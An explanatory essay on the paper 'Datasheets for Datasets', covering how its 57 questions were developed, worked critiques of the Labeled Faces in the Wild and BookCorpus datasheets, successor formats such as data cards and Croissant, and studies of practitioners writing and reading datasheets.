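# "Datasheets for Datasets" by Gebru and Colleagues

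## What the paper proposed and how its questions were made

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes that every dataset used to build machine-learning systems come with a datasheet, a document that answers a list of questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. The authors posted a first draft in March 2018 and revised it until the final version appeared in December 2021.

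A dataset is a collection of instances, such as photographs, film reviews or patient records. Many instances carry a label, the answer the developer wants a model to give. In training, a program adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels. In testing, the developer runs the trained model on new instances and counts how often it is right. The model's behavior therefore depends heavily on the training data, and much of what the developer believes about that behavior comes from the test data. Flawed data can make the model behave badly or mislead the developer about its behavior, even when the code is correct.

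The paper cites the case of a hiring tool at Amazon. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at the company had worked since 2014 on programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from patterns in CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 it was clear that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. Old CVs alone don't distinguish the traits of a good engineer from traits that happened to be common among applicants. A document stating that the data was ten years of applications, mostly from men, would not have repaired the model, but it would have made whoever was deciding to train on that data aware of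 the imbalance.

Test data can also hide a fault. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two collections of face photographs used as benchmarks for facial-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one and 86.2% in the other. Suppose a program classifies 99% of lighter-skinned faces correctly but only 70% of darker-skinned ones (both figures are invented). It would score about 95% on a test set with the second collection's proportions, and someone who saw only that score would have no reason to look further.

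Gebru ran into a related problem in her own doctoral work, as she told IEEE Pulse, a biomedical engineering magazine. Her group had trained a model to estimate who lived in a zip code from the cars visible in 50 million images of 200 American cities. They then discussed doing something similar for crime rates, but the data they could get covered arrests and reported crimes, not who had committed a crime. A user can't see this kind of mismatch in a dataset's columns and learns of it only if someone has written down how the figures were produced.

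In 2018, machine learning had no standard process for documenting datasets, so a person picking up an unfamiliar one could not expect answers to the same questions each time. Database researchers had long studied provenance, the record of where data comes from and what has happened to it. Gebru and colleagues observed that people in machine learning rarely discussed provenance and paid even less attention to documenting how datasets were made and used. Some creators did document their datasets well, and Gebru and colleagues relied on two such cases, described below. "Datasheets for Datasets" still described the field as having no standard process in the version published in 2021.

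### The analogy with electronic components

The remedy came from Gebru's work before her doctorate, when she designed circuits at Apple for products that included the first iPad. She said in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that circuit designers learn at school about ideal components that always work perfectly, but real ones do not behave that way. Manufacturers therefore supply each component with a datasheet, which engineers read before using the part in a design. It lists the stress tests the part has undergone and properties such as its tolerance, which is how far the part may differ from its stated value. An engineer can learn from it, for instance, that a part is suitable for railways but not for life-support equipment.

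The analogy with electronic components is loose. A component's datasheet is useful largely because the industry has agreed on what to test and how, so an engineer can compare two makers' parts by their figures. Datasets had no such standards in 2018. When a creator states that a sample of photographs is representative of some larger set, Gebru and colleagues want the creator to explain how anyone checked this, but there is no common test for it and no common unit for reporting the result. In their summary, the contents of a component's datasheet include operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their matching list for a dataset has motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses, but no test results. The paper took from electronics the habit of shipping a document with the product and reading it before use. It did not take the measurements that make an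 electronic datasheet trustworthy, and a dataset's datasheet is mostly its creator's own account.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

The paper has seven authors. In the January 2020 draft, Gebru was at Google, Jamie Morgenstern at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Briana Vecchione at Cornell University. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hanna Wallach, Hal Daumé III and Kate Crawford were at Microsoft Research. Daumé was also at the University of Maryland, and Crawford was also at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. By the time the final version came out, Gebru had left Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The group therefore knew well how large companies handle data, which shows in how they tested their questions.

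Gebru and colleagues wrote for two groups, dataset creators and dataset consumers. Creators collect, process and release a dataset, and would normally write its datasheet. Answering the questions should mainly help them think about their assumptions, possible harms and the consequences of using the data. Consumers choose a dataset to train or test a model, and they need enough information to choose well and to avoid misusing the data by accident.

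These purposes have somewhat different requirements. Reflection helps while creators can still change their plans, so Gebru and colleagues want them to read many of the questions before collecting any data. Consumers want a finished and accurate record. A datasheet could help its writer a lot and be of little use to anyone else, or the reverse. Gebru and colleagues also hoped to help policy makers, consumer advocates, people whose data is in a dataset and people affected by the resulting models, but they designed the questions around creators and consumers.

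### From a first list to a tested one

The authors drew up a first set of questions from their experience of datasets, misuse and bias in different fields and institutions. They then tried the questions out by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets made by other people. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of news photographs for research on face recognition. The polarity dataset, by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, is a collection of film reviews for research on telling favorable opinions from unfavorable ones.

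Gebru and colleagues picked these two datasets largely because the creators had documented them so well that most of the answers were easy to find. Trying out the questions on them revealed gaps in the list and questions that were repetitive or unclear. The trial could not show how well the list would work for a badly documented dataset. It also could not show whether answering the questions makes creators reflect, since the people answering had not created the data.

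Gebru and colleagues also tested the revised questions with product teams at two major American technology companies, which they do not name. They helped some teams write datasheets for their own data, and they watched for questions that failed to get the kind of answer they wanted. *Datasheets for Datasets* does not report how many teams took part, how long the work took or how good the resulting datasheets were. The trials helped improve the questions, but they are not evidence that datasheets lead to better datasets or models.

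Meanwhile, the authors released the draft publicly on 23 March 2018 and shared it on social media. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers sent comments. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Pang and Lee, and Erik Learned-Miller, one of the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild, so people behind both trial datasets gave input. They also thank those who attended an April 2019 workshop on documentation held by the Partnership on AI, an organization that works on good practice in the field. Finally, a team of lawyers reviewed the questions.

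The most instructive of several changes that followed came from watching the product teams. Gebru and colleagues reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, because a consumer who learns that a dataset has errors also needs to know which errors and how many. Many of the published questions can still be answered yes or no, but they are followed by a request such as "If so, please provide a description." This works better for a yes than for a no, because Gebru and colleagues only occasionally ask for the reasons behind a negative answer.

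They also added a section on uses, where the creator names the tasks the dataset could serve and those it should not be used for. Without this section, even a perfect description of the contents could leave consumers guessing whether the dataset suits their task. Of all the parts of a datasheet, this one is closest to the datasheets for electronic components, which address uses such as railways and life-support machines.

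The third change removed a separate section headed "Legal and Ethical Considerations". The authors found that product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they appeared among those about the relevant stage of the work, so they spread them through the other sections. Consent now comes up under collection, licenses under distribution, and retention limits for personal data under maintenance. This is slightly inconvenient for consumers with only legal concerns, who have to look in several places, but it seems worthwhile because teams often left the questions unanswered when they had their own section.

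The lawyers' advice also led the authors to stop asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and to ask instead for facts that bear on compliance. A dataset's creator states whether the people concerned received notice, whether they consented and whether they could later withdraw consent. A reader with legal training, rather than the creator, can then judge whether the data satisfies the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. An engineer can usually answer these factual questions, and the answers remain useful in countries with different laws.

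### The draft of 2020 and the text of 2021

Older copies of the paper are still around because it was public long before it was final, and they differ from the published text in ways that matter to anyone using the questions. The draft that Gebru and colleagues had posted by January 2020 includes the question "Does the dataset relate to people?", and a creator who answers no may skip the questions on matters such as consent and whether a reader could identify individuals. In the version of December 2021, they replaced that question with an instruction to skip the group if the dataset does not relate to people. They also added advice to read the condition broadly, so that any dataset containing text that people wrote relates to people. This includes a collection of film reviews, which a creator working from the draft could easily have missed. Finally, they added advice that creators who cannot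 answer every question should answer as many as they can rather than give up on the datasheet.

The draft and the final text also differ in smaller ways. The draft describes about one year of work on the questions, and the final text about two. In the draft, one purpose of a datasheet was to let researchers who lack access to a dataset "reconstruct" it. In the final text, the purpose is to help them create alternative datasets with similar characteristics, which is much more plausible. The draft's appendix had trial datasheets for both the photographs and the film reviews, but the published appendix has only the one for the reviews. Gebru told IEEE Pulse that a still earlier version had case studies from other industries, including clinical trials. Of these industries, the final version discusses only electronics.

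That version took up seven pages in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society. Its readership extended well beyond machine-learning researchers to people throughout computing. The printed article numbers its questions from 1 to 57, seven of which are simply "Any other comments?", whereas the 2020 draft had them as unnumbered bullets. The numbering lets two people discussing a datasheet refer to question 29 and be sure they mean the same thing. Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to vary by field and organization, and did not intend the list as a rulebook. They thought some questions suited academics releasing public data better than product teams building private datasets.

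### What the authors did not claim

Gebru and colleagues said that datasheets do not fully solve the problem of bias or other harms. Creators cannot foresee every use of their data. Checking whether a dataset treats groups of people unequally often requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and creators may not have that information, sometimes for privacy reasons. For data about people, the paper advised creators to work with experts from fields such as anthropology. It also acknowledged that a datasheet always takes time to write, and that organizations would have to change their routines and incentives to make room for it. Gebru and colleagues judged that the benefits outweighed the effort, but they did not measure either.

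The workflow in "Datasheets for Datasets" doesn't include an outside check of the answers, so a datasheet is not proof of what the data contains. If a creator writes in a datasheet that the dataset contains no confidential records, consumers learn only what the creator believes or is willing to state, and the claim still has to be checked separately.

Gebru and colleagues also did not want software to fill in the answers. They granted that automatic documentation is convenient, but argued that dataset creators who rely on it skip the reflection the questions were mainly meant to prompt. Later users of datasheets have disputed this limit more than any other in the paper.

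## Writing and reading a datasheet, stage by stage

Gebru and colleagues matched the 57 questions to stages of the work. They advise creators to read the questions on composition and collection, 28 of the 57, before gathering any data, and to answer them once collection is complete. The 2020 draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* recommended reading the whole list at the start. That is still safer, because a creator who first thinks about withdrawal of consent after collecting the data may have no way to contact the people concerned.

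| Group | Questions | When | Most telling question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1–4 | No set time | 1: For what purpose? |
| Composition | 5–20 | Read before collection, answer after it | 7: Is this a sample, and of what? |
| Collection process | 21–32 | Read before collection, answer after it | 29: Did the people consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 33–36 | Read before this work, answer after it | 34: Does the raw data survive? |
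| Uses | 37–42 | No set time | 41: Which tasks are unsuitable? |
| Distribution | 43–49 | Answer before any release, even an internal one | 47: Do third parties restrict the data? |
| Maintenance | 50–57 | Answer before any release | 53: Will anyone correct or update it? |

The last question in each group is "Any other comments?"

### Motivation and composition

The motivation answers let readers compare the creator's intended use with their own. In the trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), printed in the appendix of the 2020 draft, the stated purpose is pair matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. Picking one face out of a crowd of thousands is a different task, so a reader who needs software for that has reason for caution as early as question 1.

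A reader should learn from the composition answers what one instance is, how many there are, what larger set they came from and what is wrong with them. LFW has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, and each image is labeled with a name. 77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are White and 1.57% are aged 20 or under. The dataset's creators did not record these demographics. Researchers at Michigan State University later had three crowd workers judge each image, so the percentages are based on how people looked in the photographs.

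Question 12, on recommended splits, matters to anyone comparing scores. LFW comes in two "views", one for developing a program and one for the final test. The second has ten subsets. The developer trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each subset has been the test set once. The developer should then report the average of the ten accuracies and its standard error (their standard deviation divided by √10). A supplier who quotes a score without mentioning this procedure may have tested the program differently.

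Questions 17 to 19 apply only to data about people. They cover the groups in the dataset, whether a reader could identify anyone, and sensitive details such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Any text that people wrote counts as data about people, so these questions also apply to the film reviews in the other trial datasheet. This matters because the original postings included their writers' names and email addresses.

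### Collection and consent

Question 21 separates data that someone observed directly from data that people reported about themselves or that a program inferred. In LFW, an operator took each person's name from the caption of a news photograph, so a wrong caption produces a wrong label. The creators started from an earlier collection that software had gathered from news sites. The percentages above are skewed because the dataset reflects who was in the news.

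Five more questions in this group, 27 to 31, apply to data about people. They cover whether the data came from the people themselves or from somewhere else, whether those people were notified, whether they consented, whether they can withdraw consent, and whether anyone analyzed the possible effects on them. For notice and consent, Gebru and colleagues want the exact wording that people saw, which lets a reader judge whether the consent covers a new use. For example, someone who agreed to university research on face recognition may not have agreed to help a shop recognize its customers.

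The people photographed in LFW did not consent and had no way to withdraw. The reason given for the lack of consent is that the images and captions were already public. Newspaper publication explains how the creators could get the pictures, but it has no bearing on whether the people in them would have agreed. The answers on impact analysis and ethical review are both "Unknown".

### Preprocessing and uses

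Preprocessing can remove data that later users need, and they can't see what was removed. The creators of LFW ran a standard face detector, Viola-Jones, on the news photographs and kept only the faces it found. They then removed false detections and duplicates by hand, cropped the faces and scaled them to 250 by 250 pixels. The detector rarely picked up faces from the side, above or below, so the dataset has few of them. If it also missed some groups of people more often than others, the people it missed are absent too. A reader can work out these possible gaps only because the datasheet names the detector.

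The answers on uses are more the creator's opinion than a record, so their quality varies. In the LFW datasheet, Gebru and colleagues advise against high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. But when they answer the question about whether anything in the dataset could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, they say the risk is minimal because the data was already public. That addresses privacy at best, since a system tested mostly on White men can treat other people unfairly even if the photographs were public.

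A bare denial is even less useful. In the datasheet that accompanies *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), the whole answer to the same question is "No." A reader can't tell whether the creators looked for problems and found none or never looked.

### Distribution and maintenance

Readers can learn from the distribution answers whether they may use the data at all. LFW has no license, only a request to cite the original report, and the newspapers own the copyright in the photographs. The next answer is that third parties have imposed no restrictions, and a company's lawyer would want to know how that fits with the newspapers' copyright.

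These answers are useful only while people can find them. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), studied how nearly 1,000 papers used LFW, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, three datasets of faces and people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew them in April 2019, and the official copies of the licenses disappeared too. But copies of the images and derived datasets stayed in circulation, and researchers were still using them in 2020. None of the 38 datasets whose management Peng and colleagues examined had a DOI, the permanent identifier that question 44 is partly about. A creator would do well to keep the datasheet somewhere that will outlast the download page.

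The maintenance answers tell a reader whom to contact, where to find known errors and whether anyone will fix them. For LFW the answer on errors is a link to the creators' home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. They list the known errors there but deliberately leave them in the data, because correcting them would make new scores incomparable with old ones. This is a sensible choice for a benchmark. For training data it would be a poor one. (The page gives the number of wrongly matched pairs in the final test as six and then lists seven.)

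### What a buyer of face-recognition software should conclude

Suppose a college wants software to check students' faces against their identity cards, and a supplier advertises 99.9% accuracy on the LFW dataset. The figure is plausible, because Peng and colleagues report that the best accuracy on LFW rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% in 2021. They also report that 41 of the 49 results added to the LFW website after 2016 came from commercial systems.

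The first step is to estimate how many young people the score is based on. If the 1.57% refers to people, about 90 of the 5,749 are aged 20 or under. But only the 1,680 people with two or more photographs can appear in a matched pair, which tests whether the software recognizes the same person twice. If young people are equally common in that group, it includes about 26 of them. Software that made no mistakes on 26 people could still fail for about one young person in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. The advertised 99.9% is therefore almost no evidence of how well the software would work on the college's students.

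The score is also weak evidence of how well a program would catch impostors. The creators formed mismatched pairs by picking two people at random. Based on the datasheet's percentages, and assuming gender and race are independent, about 54% of such pairs differ in gender, race or both, and a program can reject many of these without being good at telling faces apart. Someone using a stolen card would look for one whose owner resembles them. For this reason, the makers of Fine-grained LFW, a harder version linked from the LFW home page, replaced the random mismatches with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people.

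The datasheet also lacks figures for combinations of race and gender. It gives a percentage for women and another for Black people, but none for Black women. This omission matters because Buolamwini and Gebru had found that commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to a third of darker-skinned women.

None of this shows that the software is bad or biased, because the percentages describe the test and the supplier may have trained on a much broader collection. The college should ask what that collection was and request its datasheet, along with error rates by age, gender and race on photographs taken in conditions like its own. If the supplier trained on LFW or something gathered the same way, the college would also be paying for a product built from photographs of people who were never asked for consent.

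LFW's creators reached much the same view. In 2019 a disclaimer appeared on their home page stating that they had published the dataset to help research and that it is too small to test software thoroughly. They point buyers to tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Peng and colleagues nevertheless found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their LFW results.

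### How to judge a datasheet

The LFW datasheet has faults of its own, and most of them are visible without opening the dataset.

The simplest check is arithmetic. The text gives 5,749 people, but a summary table gives 5,649. The text also gives 1,680 people with two or more images and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749. The table's average of 2.30 images per person confirms this total, since 13,233 images divided by 5,649 people would be 2.34. The youngest age band also differs, at 0–10 in the text and 0–20 in the table. The next band starts at 21, so the table must be right this time.

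Units need the same attention. Gebru and colleagues define an instance as a pair of images, but give the number of instances as counts of images and people. They also describe the demographic figures as a distribution of images in one place and of subjects in another, so 1.57% could mean about 90 people or about 208 photographs. Arithmetic can't settle which is meant, so a reader who depends on the figure has to go back to the Michigan State study.

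Some answers contradict each other. One lists whether the people were notified as "Unknown", but the answer on withdrawing consent says that nobody explicitly informed them. A reader should rely on the more specific answer and question the other "Unknown" entries.

The worst fault is answering a different question from the one asked. The answer to the question about sensitive data is that the dataset contains nothing confidential, since everything came from news stories. Confidential data is data that someone has a duty to keep private, such as a doctor's notes. Sensitive data can harm a person or expose them to discrimination even when it is public, and the question's examples include racial origin and biometric data. A collection of named faces is an obvious candidate, so the answer should be yes, but someone skimming for problems would read it as a no.

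It also helps to read the comments at the end. The frankest part of the LFW datasheet is a list of limitations under the last "Any other comments?", including possible face detector errors by race, gender and age. Someone who read only the questions on uses would miss it. It is also worth checking the sources, since a footnote gives their number as five but lists four, and the link for the "original paper" leads to the film reviews.

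The datasheet still has value despite these slips. Its main figures agree with those on the creators' home page, and readers could find most of the faults only because Gebru and colleagues wrote down enough detail to compare.

### A datasheet written afterwards by outsiders

Gebru and colleagues had good documentation to work from when they described LFW, but often there is almost none. BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books from the website Smashwords, which researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT gathered to help a program match films with books. Developers then used it to train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT, although they had little information about it beyond a short description and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* (2021), wrote the missing datasheet by examining the files.

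The description put the number of books at 11,038. Bandy and Vincent found 7,185 different ones, of which 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. Another 98 files were empty. The creators had meant to include only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, probably because they were truncated. Repeated text matters because a language model is trained on some books several times as often as others.

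Bandy and Vincent also found copyright notices throughout the text. One sentence forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" occurred 111 times. They concluded that, on a plain reading, distributing BookCorpus had broken the restrictions on many books, but they left the legal question to copyright experts. Of the 2,680 books they could match to current listings, 323 were no longer free and would have cost $930.18 in total in April 2021.

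The third problem was the mix of genres. The creators counted 2,865 romances among the 11,038 books, or 26%, and Bandy and Vincent judged romance heavily over-represented compared with a newer version of the collection. They added that no correct mix of genres exists. Whether the skew matters depends on the use, and they worried that explicit scenes written for adults could shape what a model writes for people who never chose to read them.

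Outsiders could make all three findings by counting and reading, but they could not recover how the dataset was made. The datasheet gives "Unknown" for who collected the books, when, and whether the raw files survive. Bandy and Vincent had downloaded their files through a security hole in the creators' website, and could not even confirm that these were the version used to train BERT. A late datasheet can therefore describe composition better than the creators' own would and still contain almost nothing about collection. It also comes too late for the creators to change anything.

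Bandy and Vincent's datasheet also contains an error. To estimate how many authors wrote the books, they multiplied the number of books by the ratio of authors to books on Smashwords, but they typed the number of books as 7,815 instead of 7,185. Their estimate of about 3,490 authors should be about 3,208. Anyone can correct the error because they printed the calculation, which is a good reason for dataset creators to print theirs.

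### Choices the authors leave open

Gebru and colleagues tell creators to skip questions that do not apply. But when a question is missing, a reader can't tell whether the creator judged it irrelevant or preferred to avoid it. Bandy and Vincent removed this doubt by keeping such questions in and giving their reasons in a line each. They also added questions of their own, such as who wrote the books, and marked each with a plus sign so that readers could tell them from the standard ones.

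The advice to answer as many questions as possible includes no rule for recording unanswered ones. "Unknown" in the LFW datasheet could mean that no ethical review took place, that one did and left no record, or that the writers didn't find it. In the published datasheet for the film reviews, Gebru and colleagues wrote that the answer was unknown to the datasheet's authors, which at least makes clear who didn't know. Bandy and Vincent used grades such as "Likely no" and usually gave their evidence. They gave that answer on ethical review, for instance, because the original paper mentions none. This is more useful to a reader than a blank or a confident guess, and a creator could also add who might know the answer.

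Datasets that keep changing are the hardest case. When changes are infrequent, Gebru and colleagues recommend issuing an updated datasheet with each new version. This works for a collection revised once a year, but not for a stream of messages or sensor readings, where any count of instances is immediately out of date. For these, *Datasheets for Datasets* suggested in draft giving the number of instances per second instead of a total, but the final version only warns that such datasets may pose problems.

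A rate can replace the count in question 6, but it answers little else. The shares of different groups, the error rate and the range of dates can all change while the rate stays the same. One workable approach is to separate the answers that stay fixed, such as the purpose, the source and the wording of the consent, from those that change, and to date every figure in the second group. Anyone who trains a model on the stream would then save a copy of the data they used, with its own datasheet, because otherwise nobody could later establish what the model had learned from.

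A datasheet can go out of date even if its dataset never changes. LFW was a research benchmark for years before suppliers began to use it in advertising, and some BookCorpus authors began charging for their books after the collection was made. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to look for consent and misuse problems that the creators didn't list, because such problems may have changed since the dataset was new or may arise from the user's own plans. The date on a datasheet is therefore one of the first things to check, but none of the 57 questions is about when the answers were written.

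## How companies and researchers have used datasheets, and what went wrong

Product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying datasheets by January 2020, according to *Datasheets for Datasets*. By then, academic researchers had also released several datasets with datasheets, such as RecipeQA, a set of questions about cooking recipes.

Anyone can read and judge a published datasheet, but the only evidence for the company pilots is one sentence in *Datasheets for Datasets*, most of whose authors then worked at Google or Microsoft. The paper doesn't say how many teams took part or how many datasheets they wrote. Its final version, almost two years later, still says the pilots "have begun", so readers can't tell whether they had grown, stalled or ended. Outsiders can't check internal use in 2026 either. A company that builds a private dataset has little reason to publish its datasheet,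 so neither a lack of public datasheets nor a public statement of support would show how many its teams write.

The idea also spread in altered forms. Researchers at Google, including Gebru, proposed model cards, which describe a trained model, its intended uses and measured performance. Google also released a data card, a shorter form of datasheet, with its Open Images dataset. Researchers at IBM proposed factsheets for whole AI services, which record whether the datasets behind a service have datasheets. Another group developed the Dataset Nutrition Label, designed to look like a food label, at about the same time as datasheets. Gebru and colleagues accepted that some teams would write less than a full datasheet, because dataset creators will probably write documentation only if it fits the way they already work.

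### Datasheet, data card or Croissant

Dataset creators today can document their work in prose, in a summary called a data card, or in a file for software to read. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes the version Google developed, which arranges information by theme in rows and columns. Each row becomes more detailed from left to right and may link to further documents, so readers in a hurry can read only the left-hand columns.

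Croissant, the format for software, splits the description of a dataset into named fields that a program can search and check. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 fields in version 1.1. Ten are core fields, such as name, license and language. The other 20 are "responsible AI" fields, such as collection methods, known biases and who labeled the data. Their designers drew partly on datasheets, but none of the 30 fields is specifically for consent, notice, ethical review or funding. A creator can mention consent under collection methods, but a program looking for datasets whose subjects consented would have no dedicated field to search.

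| Format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full datasheet | Reasons, exact consent wording and warnings, in the creator's own words | Easy searching and comparison by software |
| Data card | The main facts, arranged for quick reading, with links to more | Detail that the creator leaves out or puts behind a link |
| Croissant | Fields that software can search and check across many datasets | Separate places for consent, notice, ethical review and funding |

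Croissant covers over 700,000 datasets, according to Arda and colleagues, who take the figure from MLCommons, the consortium that develops the format. But hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically, and those files include only what software can infer from the data, such as column names and types. A dataset can therefore count toward the 700,000 even if nobody has documented how it was made.

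A rule at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is better evidence that people are documenting their data. According to Arda and colleagues, the conference's 2026 guidance requires every dataset submission to include a Croissant file with responsible-AI information. Authors have to supply that information themselves because a hosting site can't infer it. In surveys of dataset authors after the 2025 conference had accepted its papers, 16% reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and generating the Croissant file. The rule applies only to researchers who submit datasets to the conference, not to what companies do with private data.

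### Engineers who were given a datasheet

Documentation is useful only if it changes what readers notice or do. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested this with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were learning to. Each received a problem from an imaginary chain of jewelry stores, which wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and later to recognize repeat offenders and spot suspicious behavior. They also received 171 face photographs and had about 25 minutes to plan, thinking aloud, how they would use them.

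Boyd had built faults into the task. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to this use. Eleven of the 23 participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet in which Boyd had acknowledged both the skew and the doubt about consent.

The main measure was when each participant first mentioned an ethical problem. After the task, an interviewer first asked general questions, then asked directly about ethical or legal issues.

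| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Boyd concluded that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues more often and at an earlier stage. Boyd could not reliably time the first mention of an issue, because some participants came to see a problem gradually.

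The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about 15% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). The result is somewhat more convincing because four of the seven datasheet users who raised an issue were reading the datasheet when they first did so. The other three, like all four participants who noticed something without a datasheet, were looking at the photographs or the problem statement.

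One participant read the datasheet in order and joked that much of it didn't matter for the task, but then reached the question of whether anyone had analyzed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was just "No." Learning that nobody had done this analysis was enough to make the participant stop and remark, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

The datasheet's length put participants off less than Boyd had feared. Ten of the 11 participants who had a datasheet opened it without encouragement. Three complained that it was long and stopped reading, but all three returned to it when they had questions about the data. All four participants who considered looking for a different dataset had datasheets.

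Boyd also suggests that an easier remedy, asking engineers about ethical issues during development, could help a lot. By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 participants had named an ethical issue, many only because they were asked. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when more people than usual may have been thinking about race and policing. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets", sat on Boyd's dissertation committee, although the detailed, mixed results don't read like advocacy.

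A larger limitation is that Boyd wrote the datasheet knowing exactly what was wrong with the data. The experiment therefore tested the effect of reading a frank datasheet, and ordinary dataset creators may not write such a frank one.

### Practitioners who had to write one

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied the people who write datasheets. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large, unnamed technology company. Between two interviews, each practitioner received a 15-page form containing all the datasheet questions and was asked to answer them for a dataset from recent work.

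Only one of the 11 datasheets the researchers analyzed was detailed throughout. Most participants answered the first part of a question but ignored the request for a description that followed. One said they "didn't need to read the small text". Gebru and colleagues had added those requests to avoid yes-or-no answers, but at this company that mostly didn't work. Participants who didn't know an answer often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague for help.

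People lacked knowledge about the data partly because of how the company divided the work. Those who trained models often didn't know how the data had been collected, and those who ran the collection often didn't know how others would process or label it, so no single person could have filled in the whole form well. "Datasheets for Datasets" treats dataset creators as one group with a shared view of the dataset, but in a large company they may be several teams that rarely talk.

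Heger and colleagues were most concerned that participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, meaning the effort to make AI systems fair, safe and respectful of privacy. Some had to be prompted more than once. Participants mainly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and paid much less attention to whether they should. Five answered "no", or something similar, to the question about unsuitable tasks. Another objected to speculating about harm at all, arguing that people can abuse any data.

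Participants expected datasheets to preserve knowledge when colleagues left, help new team members and prevent repeated work. One team had already started keeping short datasheets of its own, after training a model on data whose origin nobody had recorded. But the form took most people between 30 minutes and three hours. One participant said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," and the time had to come from work that managers valued more.

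Two of the five researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets", and the team rightly states that the study is not an evaluation of datasheets. The researchers gave participants every question at once, without the advice on when to answer each one, and did not adapt the list to the company. Ten of the 14 participants chose streaming datasets, which keep growing, though the researchers had asked for static ones. Complaints about length and irrelevant questions may be largely due to this setup. The participants were also describing data that already existed, when it was too late to change how anyone collected it.

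Those reasons don't fully explain why people failed to connect the questions with harm. Several questions explicitly mention unfair treatment or offensive content, yet people who read them still thought first of permissions. A company that sends its staff the questions without explaining their purpose or allowing time to answer them will probably get similar answers.

### What dataset pages leave out

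Public documentation has similar gaps, so the short answers from 14 people at one company might not be unusual. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. The study was first published at a 2023 conference, so it describes these sites as they were then or earlier.

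The researchers built a checklist largely from the datasheet questions. They left out the questions on distribution, which made little sense for datasets already on a public site. For each item they recorded 1 if the information was on the page where users download the data, 0 if it was missing, and "not applicable" if the item didn't fit the dataset. The average is the completeness score. A 1 means only that some information was present, and that information could be vague or wrong.

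Very few datasets scored above 50%. The pages were most complete on uses, followed by motivation, and least complete on collection and processing. Ninety-five percent listed tasks people had already used the data for, but only 2% listed a use to avoid. About half described how the data was collected, and 19% gave the collection period. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent. None of the 100 had an analysis of possible effects on the people concerned or a list of known errors.

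The hosting site strongly affects which items are present. Every UC Irvine page and 92% of the Hugging Face pages linked to work that used the dataset, but no page on the other two sites did, probably because the first two sites have a standard place for such links. Rondina and colleagues conclude that hosts could do a lot to improve documentation, and a required field for unsuitable uses would be an obvious first step.

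Some of the missing information exists elsewhere. Arda and colleagues' annotators checked 102 dataset papers by hand. All of them included a description of how the data was collected and 95% included limitations, but only 24% included a license. Of the repository pages, 79% had license information. The two samples contain different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that readers often need the paper to learn how the data was made and the download page to learn whether they may use it.

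### Whether software should fill in the answers

If the information is already in a paper, software could copy it into the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues opposed this because they wanted dataset creators to reflect. Many practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study wanted as much automation as possible, both to save time and because they worried that manually written answers would go out of date. One argued that automated answers would probably be more accurate.

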